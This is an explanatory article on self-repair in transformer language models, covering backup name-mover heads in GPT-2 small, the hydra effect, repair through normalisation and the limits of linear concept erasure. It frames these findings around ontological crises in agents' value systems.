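# Self-repair in language models and whether erasing a concept removes it

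## Removing a concept from a language model, and how to tell whether it is gone

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model to produce much the same output after a researcher disables one of its parts, because later parts of the network change what they contribute. Most research on it belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, but it also bears on a question about the values of artificial agents. An agent's goals refer to things in its picture of the world, and some of those things may disappear from that picture as it changes. One proposed way to study such a change is to delete a concept from a trained model's internal activations and observe whether the model's goals or behaviour change. If neither changes, the goals may not depend on the concept, or the deletion may have failed. A researcher who looks only at the output cannot distinguish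 between these explanations.

### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when an agent loses a concept on which its goal depends. An ontology here is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state the ontology allows. When the agent adopts a better ontology, the old utility function may have nothing to apply to, and the agent faces an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology may contain no atoms, and it is then unclear how the agent should rate any state of the world. The community site LessWrong describes a human case in which a believer who loses faith in God finds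 that many old motivations no longer make sense and has to rebuild a set of preferences.

As a remedy, de Blanc explored translating the new ontology into the old one. Let U assign utilities to the states of the old ontology, O₀, and let φ map each state of the new ontology, O₁, to one old state, or to several with some probability each. Then U∘φ assigns utilities to the new states. A program searched for the φ that let each ontology simulate the other as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to be at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. The program matched the two right ends and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old interior ones, so the agent still heads for the right end. This result is intuitive, but the method needs a small, explicit list of states, and de Blanc called it ad hoc.

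A language model's concepts, as far as anyone can locate them, are patterns in the numbers that pass between its layers, not entries in a list. Simulated concept elimination means deleting one of those patterns from a trained model to imitate an agent that no longer has the concept. The imitation is partial at best, since an agent that gives up the concept of atoms for quantum physics also gains a new theory, but researchers can carry it out on existing models.

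### How a transformer computes

Most of these experiments use transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps to free space for other information.

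Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of many neurons, small units that respond to some pattern in the stream and add a fixed vector to it in proportion. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream at token position t after layer l is

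z_t^l = z_t^(l−1) + a_t^l + m_t^l,

where a is the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. A final matrix then turns the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, as long as the divisor stays the same. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head and neuron raises or lowers the score of a given next token.

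### A concept as a direction

Deleting a concept from a model requires a guess about where the model represents it. The usual guess is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction. To find it, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept (say, whether a noun is plural) from the activations. The probe's weights define a direction v, and the further an activation lies along v, the higher the probability the probe assigns to "plural".

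Projecting the concept out means subtracting from each activation h its part along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v,

where v has length one. Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), let a plural noun have the activation (2, 1), and let a singular noun have the activation (−0.4, −2.2). The products h·v are 2 and −2, so the probe separates the nouns easily. Subtracting 2v from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6). Adding 2v to (−0.4, −2.2) also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two nouns differed only along v, and after the projection nothing distinguishes them. Real activations have far more dimensions, and two words may differ along many of them at once. The projection then leaves all the other differences in place, including any that also go with being plural.

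### What goes in when something comes out

Projection sets one direction of the stream to zero. Researchers also ablate whole components by replacing the output of a head or a layer with some other value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt, and researchers average the results over several such prompts (McGrath and colleagues used 15). If a component outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, mean ablation inserts 0, a value that never occurs in normal operation. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1, both of which are normal, though either may be wrong for the current prompt.

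The choice of replacement value can decide the result of an ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information that later layers needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that misleads them. Spoofing happens when the inserted value makes the input look like a different one or conflicts with everything else in the stream. Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage, reasoning that any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resample ablation. At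 least on this task, most of the damage measured by the common methods came from the inserted value. A change in behaviour after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model needed what was removed.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Little or no change after a removal is also hard to interpret, as comparing two measures of a component's importance shows. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output score by itself. To find it, a researcher can remove the component, hold every other component at the value it had in the intact model, and measure how far the score falls. The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher removes the component and lets everything after it respond. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. One would expect it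 to be at least as large, since removing an important component should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

They illustrate how this can happen with a toy model. An input u sets a component x, so that x = u in normal operation, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f stands for everything downstream of x. Which functions f would leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to zero? One is f = −x, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure: f cancels whatever x contributes. Another is a function that equals 0 while x = u and equals u otherwise. They call this case self-repair, because f does nothing until x goes missing and then supplies the lost amount. With u = 3 the two cases work out as follows.

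| Case | y in the intact model | y with x set to 0 | y with x set to 0 and f held at its old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In both rows, the total effect is zero and the direct effect is 3, since y falls by 3 when f is held fixed. The two effects therefore don't distinguish an f that was already counteracting x from one that was inactive. Telling these cases apart requires looking at f in the intact model.

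In real models the offset is rarely complete, so it has to be measured. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the direct effect of the ablated head. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, and resample ablation brings that effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later parts of the model have made up three fifths of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components did worse without the head.

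Self-repair, as defined, does not require a mechanism whose function is repair. The figure in the example could come from a spare head that contributed nothing before and now contributes 0.3, or from a neuron that used to lower the logit by 0.3 and has stopped. Rushing and Nanda point out that normalisation can also contribute. Removing a head often shrinks the stream slightly, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token's logit was 10, removing a head that contributed 0.5 leaves 9.5. If the remaining contributions then grow by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5. This is a self-repair of 0.19 with no change in the output of any later head or neuron.

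### Three meanings of "removed"

The experiments described so far removed components, but experiments that remove concepts rest on a similar argument. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a model uses a property for a task, deleting the property should hurt its performance, and that if the deletion makes little difference, the property was not an important factor. This is reasonable, but it does not distinguish three possible effects of an edit. The edit may make the concept unreadable, so that no probe can recover it from the activations, it may stop the model's later layers from using the concept, and it may change the model's behaviour. An edit succeeds only if the concept is afterwards neither available to later computation nor used by it, and neither a probe nor a behavioural test can establish this alone.

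**A probe can detect a concept that the model does not use.** *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a forerunner of *Amnesic Probing*, found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model answered incorrectly.

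In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features. Some features mattered both to the probe and to the model's choice between "True" and "False", while others mattered mainly to the probe. Deleting the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, but shifted the probe's reading almost five times as far as deleting the shared features did. An experimenter who judged the edits by the probe would therefore have chosen the features with less effect on the model's answers.

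**Linear probes can lose the ability to read a concept while the model's behaviour stays nearly the same.** Elazar and colleagues worked with BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe, projected out what it found, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Before the removal, a probe could tell where phrases begin with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information took 36 directions, and word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model handles phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them at the point of the edit. The result depends somewhat on the set-up, since the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the experimenters hid the word to be predicted.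 The method can also harm word prediction. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%.

**Behaviour can change while the concept stays readable.** *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with a two-number example. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe relies on the first copy. Projecting that copy out leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refitted probe, trained afresh after the edit, recovers y perfectly from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if later layers take y from the first position, and doesn't change if they take it from the second. The concept is equally present in both cases. Small transformers that Jiang trained to track the nesting depth of brackets behaved like the first case. The edit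 reduced their accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 1.000.

Image classifiers show a related pattern when researchers try to make them forget a class of objects. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or almost zero, but a linear probe on the network's internal representation still identified the class 70 to 83% of the time. A model's performance can also collapse for reasons that have little to do with any particular concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed 738 random directions from BERT as a control for an equally large edit, word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 12.31%.

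**A concept can be unreadable to one kind of probe and still be usable.** Most of this work uses linear probes. The matching standard of success is linear guardedness, defined in *LEACE* (2023), which holds when no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Suppose a statement is true when two coordinates have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the four points are equally common, no linear probe beats a constant guess, but multiplying the two coordinates always gives the answer. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a nonlinear probe can readily recover a concept after linear erasure. MLP layers are nonlinear, so a model's own later layers might also recover it.

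A concept can also leak in a subtler way, through the choices of a classifier trained on representations from which it was erased. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) studies this for simple classifiers, counting a concept as erased if no classifier of the same simple type can recover it. If the new classifier chooses between two answers, its choices cannot reveal the concept, under certain assumptions, but with more than two answers they can reveal it completely. A language model falls into the second case because its last step is a choice among thousands of tokens.

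*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way to measure these failures. It scores an edit on completeness, meaning how thoroughly it changed the target concept, and on selectivity, meaning how little it disturbed everything else. The scores come from a separate probe, trained on different data from the probe that guided the edit. For a concept with two values, a complete removal should leave this separate probe at 50/50. If it still gives 90% to "plural", it is 0.4 away from even odds by the usual measure of distance between probabilities, and the completeness score is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. In tests on BERT, no method scored well on both measures across all layers, and methods that delete a concept did far worse than methods that switch it to its opposite value. These scores describe what a probe can read, not whether the model used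 the concept. An edit can also end that use without changing the model's output, if the model has another way to reach the same answer. For instance, a model may choose the verb in "the boys run" by grammatical number, but it may also have met the phrase often enough to complete it from memory.

### Four readings of unchanged behaviour

If a researcher projects out a concept on which a goal seems to depend and the model acts as before, the goal may not need the concept, but there are four other possible explanations. First, spare components may have taken over. Interpretability researchers have reported backup heads and later attention layers that become more important when an edit disables the parts normally responsible. Second, the edit may have reduced opposition that was already there. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components which seem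 to compensate are counterweights, which push against the ablated component in the intact model and push less when its signal weakens. Third, the model may have had nothing to compensate for, because the edit deleted only one copy or direction of the concept and later layers could use others, as in Jiang's example. Fourth, the edit may have failed in this way because the method was not thorough enough. On this view, an erasure that left nothing for any linear probe to find would have removed the concept, and if the behaviour survived that, the case that the model can do without the concept would be much stronger.

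## The view that spare components take over: backup heads in a name-completion task

The best evidence that a language model has spare components comes from a study of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain every step the model takes to continue a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher.

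### How the model finds "Mary"

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a task. The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

Three heads detect the repetition directly. At the second "John", they attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Six others detect it in two steps. Two previous-token heads record at "went" that the word before it was "John". Four induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, then attend from the second "John" to "went".

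Four more heads suppress the repeated name. They act at the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word, and they attend to the second "John". An attention head computes a vector called a query at its own position, compares it with a vector at each earlier position, and reads mostly from the positions that match. The suppressing heads change the next group's queries so that those heads attend less to "John". The suppressing heads' output carries both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has more influence. When Wang and colleagues replaced both signals with their opposites, the margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" led by almost as much as "Mary" had.

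Three name mover heads then produce the answer by attending mainly to "Mary" and copying it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two further heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

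### What happened without the name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar of the sentence but carries no information about which name is the answer. The margin fell by only 5%, though one would expect the model to fail with apparently nothing left to copy "Mary".

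Wang and colleagues then measured each head's direct effect on the margin, as they had done to find the name movers, to see what was now producing the answer. The three name movers had the largest positive effects in the intact model, but in the damaged model the largest came from heads that had contributed only slightly before. They selected eight of these heads and named them backup name mover heads. Rushing and Nanda regard this finding as the discovery of self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues treat it as an instance of the hydra effect.

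Four of the eight backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues classed as a backup every head outside the other groups that changed the margin by more than 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Two of the eight cannot respond to the removal of the name movers. They are in layer 9, which also contains two of the name movers and is below the third, and heads in the same layer run in parallel. Removing the name movers therefore leaves these two heads' outputs unchanged and can change only how those outputs affect later parts of the model.

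The later backups do respond, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains roughly how. When the name movers copy "Mary", their output changes the queries of the backup heads so that these attend less to "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it. The researchers also tried removing only the residual-stream direction that raises the score of "Mary" from the name movers' output as the backups received it, and most of the backups changed little. Some other part of the output must control them, but the researchers did not identify it. Spare heads account for only part of the repair in this task. By the researchers' measure, 39% of it comes from the two negative name movers, which push less against "Mary" once the name movers have stopped copying it.

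Wang and colleagues guessed that the model has spare heads because of dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero at each step and so discourages a model from depending on any single one. But models trained without dropout also repair themselves, so dropout is not necessary for the effect.

### Why a good explanation can leave out the spares

Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who has found one of the circuits can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly and has no reason to look for the other. Wang and colleagues use this example to argue that a circuit should pass a second test, in which researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still perform alike.

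They compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backups and no negative name movers. On intact sentences the simpler circuit's margin was closer to the full model's, within 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. The simpler circuit did much worse than the model only when they removed heads from both. The larger circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but not when they searched for the heads whose removal would drive circuit and model furthest apart. That gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even a circuit that included the backups left out much of what the model can do when damaged. Chen and Yang (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incompleteness of this kind to either-or arrangements, which standard search methods often detect only in part.

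### How much the backups take over

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same heads and measured the takeover in more detail. It removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. On its prompts, the margin was 2.57 before any heads were removed.

| Heads removed | Losses from removing each head alone, added up | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
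| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage while the other is in place. Removing both does 1.9 times the damage predicted by adding their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the sum is about right. This is what we would expect if each group can perform much of the other's function. The eleven heads don't account for the whole margin, since about half of it remains without them.

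The direct effects of the heads show where the compensation comes from. In the intact model, the three name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin and the eight backups 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups thus make up 1.11 of the 2.52 lost, and the other heads make up slightly more, 1.17. Some of that 1.17 probably comes from the negative name movers, since Wang and colleagues also saw their opposition weaken. These figures support the view that spare heads take over, but the backups account for only about half of the compensation.

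The backups are also only partly spare, because they already contribute something in the intact model and gradually become more important as the name movers weaken. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. Removing a backup as well did more damage at each step, with the average loss rising from 0.047 to 0.104. The loss from removing random heads stayed close to zero.

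### Conditional co-ablation

The usual way to rank heads by importance is to remove them one at a time from the intact model. This ranks a spare head too low, because the heads it could replace are still working. Conditional co-ablation instead measures how much more a head matters once a chosen set of main heads has been removed.

Let S be the set of main heads and u another head. Write z for the logits of the intact model, and give z a subscript for whatever has been removed. Removing u changes the logits by

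d_u = z − z_u

in the intact model, and by

d_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S+u)

in the model that has already lost S. The score is the growth in the size of this change:

score(u) = E(d_(u|S)) − E(d_u).

To find the size E(v) of a change v, one takes its variance over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability p_i in the intact model:

E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − m)², with m = Σ p_i v_i,

and averages the result over prompts. Subtracting the mean m makes sense because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were.

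Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, with probability 0.5 each. In the intact model, removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, so the mean change is 0.05 and the size is 0.0025. Without the name movers, removing it lowers the logit by 0.4, so the mean change is 0.2 and the size is 0.04. The head's score is the difference between the two sizes, 0.0375. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 0.4 in both cases scores zero, however important it is. The method does not require the correct answer, but a researcher has to specify the main heads.

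Gong and colleagues also prove that one common kind of search in the intact model can miss a spare completely. Let q be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Let b and n be two other heads, each with an output of 1 unless someone removes it, and let the logits be

z = z_rest + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is the change in logits that produces the answer and z_rest is everything else. The head n does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant to the answer. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Removing b or n then has no effect, a small change in either has no effect, and their activations are equal. A method that scores each head from these three measurements must therefore give b and n the same score. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, which now supplies the whole of w. Removing b destroys the answer, while removing n still changes nothing. Conditional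 co-ablation gives b a score of E(w) and n a score of zero.

This is the self-repair case from McGrath and colleagues' toy model, with the spare component made explicit. The proof covers only methods that assess each head by its own behavior in the intact model. A researcher might still find a spare head by examining its relation to other heads, or by knowing what kind of head to look for.

### Whether the method finds the real backups

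Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and removing heads one at a time scored 0.603. The best of the standard methods that estimate each head's importance in the intact model was AtP* GradDrop, a gradient-based method with a correction for self-repair, which scored 0.665. Four of the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, and six of its top twenty, were backups on Wang and colleagues' list, while none of the top eight from AtP* were.

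The comparison favours the new method because AtP* was given no information about the name movers. When Gong and colleagues calculated AtP* scores with and without the name movers and took the difference, the result was 0.938, almost the same as their own method's. Measuring effects only in the damaged model gave just 0.758. Finding the backups therefore depends on comparing the intact and damaged models, and the particular measure of importance matters little. An earlier version of the paper reported a smaller advantage for the new method, 0.91 against 0.82.

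This comparison may be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, and a method that does the same could be expected to agree with them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. It consisted of five heads that attend to the answer and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of them were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, while removing heads one at a time scored 0.444.

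The eight backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any serious damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal did to the margin, and in the size of the resulting change in output. When they used these sets in place of the name movers, the average score fell to 0.40, somewhat worse than guessing. Normalisation can produce self-repair without any change in a later head, but it does not explain the result, because the score rose to 0.983 when they held the divisors at their values from the intact model.

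A head can become more important without repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response makes a difference. They removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the response had been restoring part of the model's performance. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered the margin by 0.27, though this figure varied widely between samples of prompts. Freezing the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a listed backup. That drop may have been larger because a frozen negative name mover keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength. The test is good evidence that the backups take part in the repair, but it does not show that they are its main source.

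The intact model did contain clues to these eight heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the answer scored 0.96. So, unlike head b in the proof, these backups are not perfectly hidden in the intact model. But the attention ranking only helps a researcher who already knows what the spare heads read, and the joint-activity ranking did not pick out a good substitute for the backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking, and compared the margins with those after removing the listed backups. The average difference was 1.79 for the joint-activity ranking, 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. Even the closest match, from conditional co-ablation, was loose and only moderately better than a random choice.

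### Other models and other tasks

GPT-2 small's circuit for the name-completion task is the only one with a documented list of backup heads, so tests elsewhere have to be less direct. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy, a task for induction heads. They removed the four strongest induction heads, ranked the rest by conditional co-ablation, and then removed the top ten of those.

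In all eight models, this lowered performance more than removing the four induction heads and ten random heads. The ratio between the two losses ranged from 1.88 in Pythia-160M to 22.46 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing each model's next ten induction heads instead did more damage than the method's choice in three of the eight models, and AtP* did slightly better than the method on average across the families. These results show that heads outside the main group account for much of the remaining performance in many models. They are weaker evidence that those heads take over, because the test measures the total loss and not whether the extra heads mattered less before the main group was removed.

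Gong and colleagues also compared the scores directly with repair in GPT-2 small. They removed four groups of heads, using three forms of prompt for each group, then froze the other heads one at a time to measure how much of the repair each one did. The scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. Outside the name task, a high score is a poor guide to how much repair a given head does.

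### Spare routes and the deletion of concepts

If GPT-2 small has more than one way to bring "Mary" to the output, a larger model may have more than one way to bring information about a statement's truth to the part of the network that chooses an action. If a researcher disabled only the heads that carry this information in the intact model and the behaviour did not change, they might wrongly conclude that the model's goal does not depend on truth. By the same mistaken reasoning, the 5% drop would mean that GPT-2 small can complete the sentence without copying "Mary". Gong and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which a behaviour appears, from an analysis of the intact model, to have been removed when the model has rerouted it.

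A list of important parts drawn from the intact model may therefore miss parts that can carry the concept. The researcher can improve the list by repeating the measurements after the edit, removing whatever has become more important, and continuing until the behaviour changes. However, the search needs a correct starting set, and each round of removal makes it more likely that the behaviour fails because of general damage. There is also no clear point at which to stop if the behaviour never changes. In the name-completion task, half of the margin remained after the removal of all eleven name movers and backups.

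The evidence is narrow. The central experiments tested one small model from 2019, GPT-2 small, on choosing between two first names in sentences built from templates. None of them involved a concept on which a goal depends. It is also uncertain whether the same mechanism would respond to deleting a direction. The model's backup heads do not seem to depend much on the direction that raises the score of "Mary", so deleting only that direction might not make them more active.

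The most important limit is that these heads move a name from one place to another, and the experiments did not delete the name itself. "Mary" stayed in the residual stream at its own position throughout, and the backups read it there, just as the name movers had. The experiments thus demonstrate a second route to one stored copy, not a second copy. Editing the stream at the last position after layer 9 would leave that copy available to the backups in layers 10 and 11. If an edit completely removed "Mary" from its own position before layer 9, and from every other position to which earlier layers had copied it, neither group of heads would have a name to move.

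## The hydra effect, and how much of the damage is repaired

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair like that of GPT-2 small in a much larger model as it recalled facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when its old ones were cut off. They measured only a partial recovery, although the name suggests a full one. At some depths, most of that recovery did not come from attention layers.

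### Removing whole layers

The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its design followed Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts, each a factual statement from the Counterfact collection with the last part left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

For each prompt, they ran the intact model and recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, in this case "baseball". They then applied resample ablation to one layer at the last position, let the later layers respond, and recorded the direct effects again. Results varied a lot between replacements, so they averaged over 15 of them.

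The compensatory effect (CE) of an ablation is the sum of the changes in the later layers:

CE = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers),

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the damaged model minus its direct effect in the intact one. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". After its removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and the later MLP layers, which together used to subtract 1.0, subtract only 0.3. Each of these changes is worth 0.7, so CE is 1.4 and the model has made up 70% of the loss.

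Both kinds of change occurred in the real model. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers lowered the top-ranked token's score in the intact model, but lowered it less after the ablation.

### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer on every prompt and fitted a straight line predicting the compensatory effect from the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was good only for layers in the middle of the network and somewhat later. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them does great damage because so much later computation depends on them. The last layers have few layers after them to respond. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance.

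The share of variance explained measures how predictable the response was, not how large it was. If the model always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance. The line's slope measures the size of the response relative to the loss. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the response was smaller than the loss. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit.

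The source of the response also changed with depth. Later attention layers accounted for much more of it when the ablated layer was early, so the hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later attention layer contributes more, matters most for early layers. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that subtracted less. The 92% therefore mostly reflects this reduced subtraction.

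These results are a problem for anyone who ranks components by how much damage their removal causes. McGrath and colleagues warn that the network may compensate best for the loss of its more important components. They add that such rankings are still somewhat informative, because the compensation is usually incomplete.

### Dropout and "natural dropout"

Self-repair does not require dropout, since it occurs in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers used neither dropout nor the related technique of skipping whole layers at random. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2.

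McGrath and colleagues note that a capacity for repair looks like a waste of parameters, since no one removes a layer from a model in ordinary use. They conjecture that it is useful during training. Training changes a network in many small steps, and if a step occasionally breaks a component, a network that can work without that component is harmed less. They call this "natural dropout" and say that it would need further research. A test would have to show that training does break components in this way, and that repair develops in response.

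### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time while models processed ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. They repeated it on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. A head typically matters on only a few tokens, so many of their comparisons used only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

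Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average, and removing the heads left a small but noticeable loss. A researcher who ablates a component that the model depends on should therefore usually see some loss somewhere in a large sample of text.

Repair varies widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of them, the logit fell on average by less than the direct effect. On some tokens there was almost no repair, while on others the repair exceeded the damage, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. The other two heads showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit, although one of them had large direct effects. Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as "the model repairs 70% of the damage to any late head", and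 conclude that self-repair probably has several causes. The 70% from the factual prompts therefore applies to certain layers of one model, and it does not predict how much of the damage will be repaired for a particular head on a particular token.

### Repair by normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In this model, the last attention layer and the last MLP layer run in parallel, so no head or neuron comes after those heads. Only the final normalisation can respond, which suggests a cause of self-repair outside the heads and neurons.

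Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer. Let r be the final stream in the intact model, S the number by which normalisation divides it, and L the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the result,

logit = (r·L)/S.

The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S'. The new logit is

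logit' = (r·L + ΔH·L)/S'.

Here r·L equals S times the old logit, and ΔH·L equals S times the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE. Substituting both and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) logit + (S/S') ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δlogit minus ΔDE, which simplifies to

self-repair = (S/S' − 1)(logit + ΔDE).

If the divisor stays the same, S/S' is 1 and the repair is zero.

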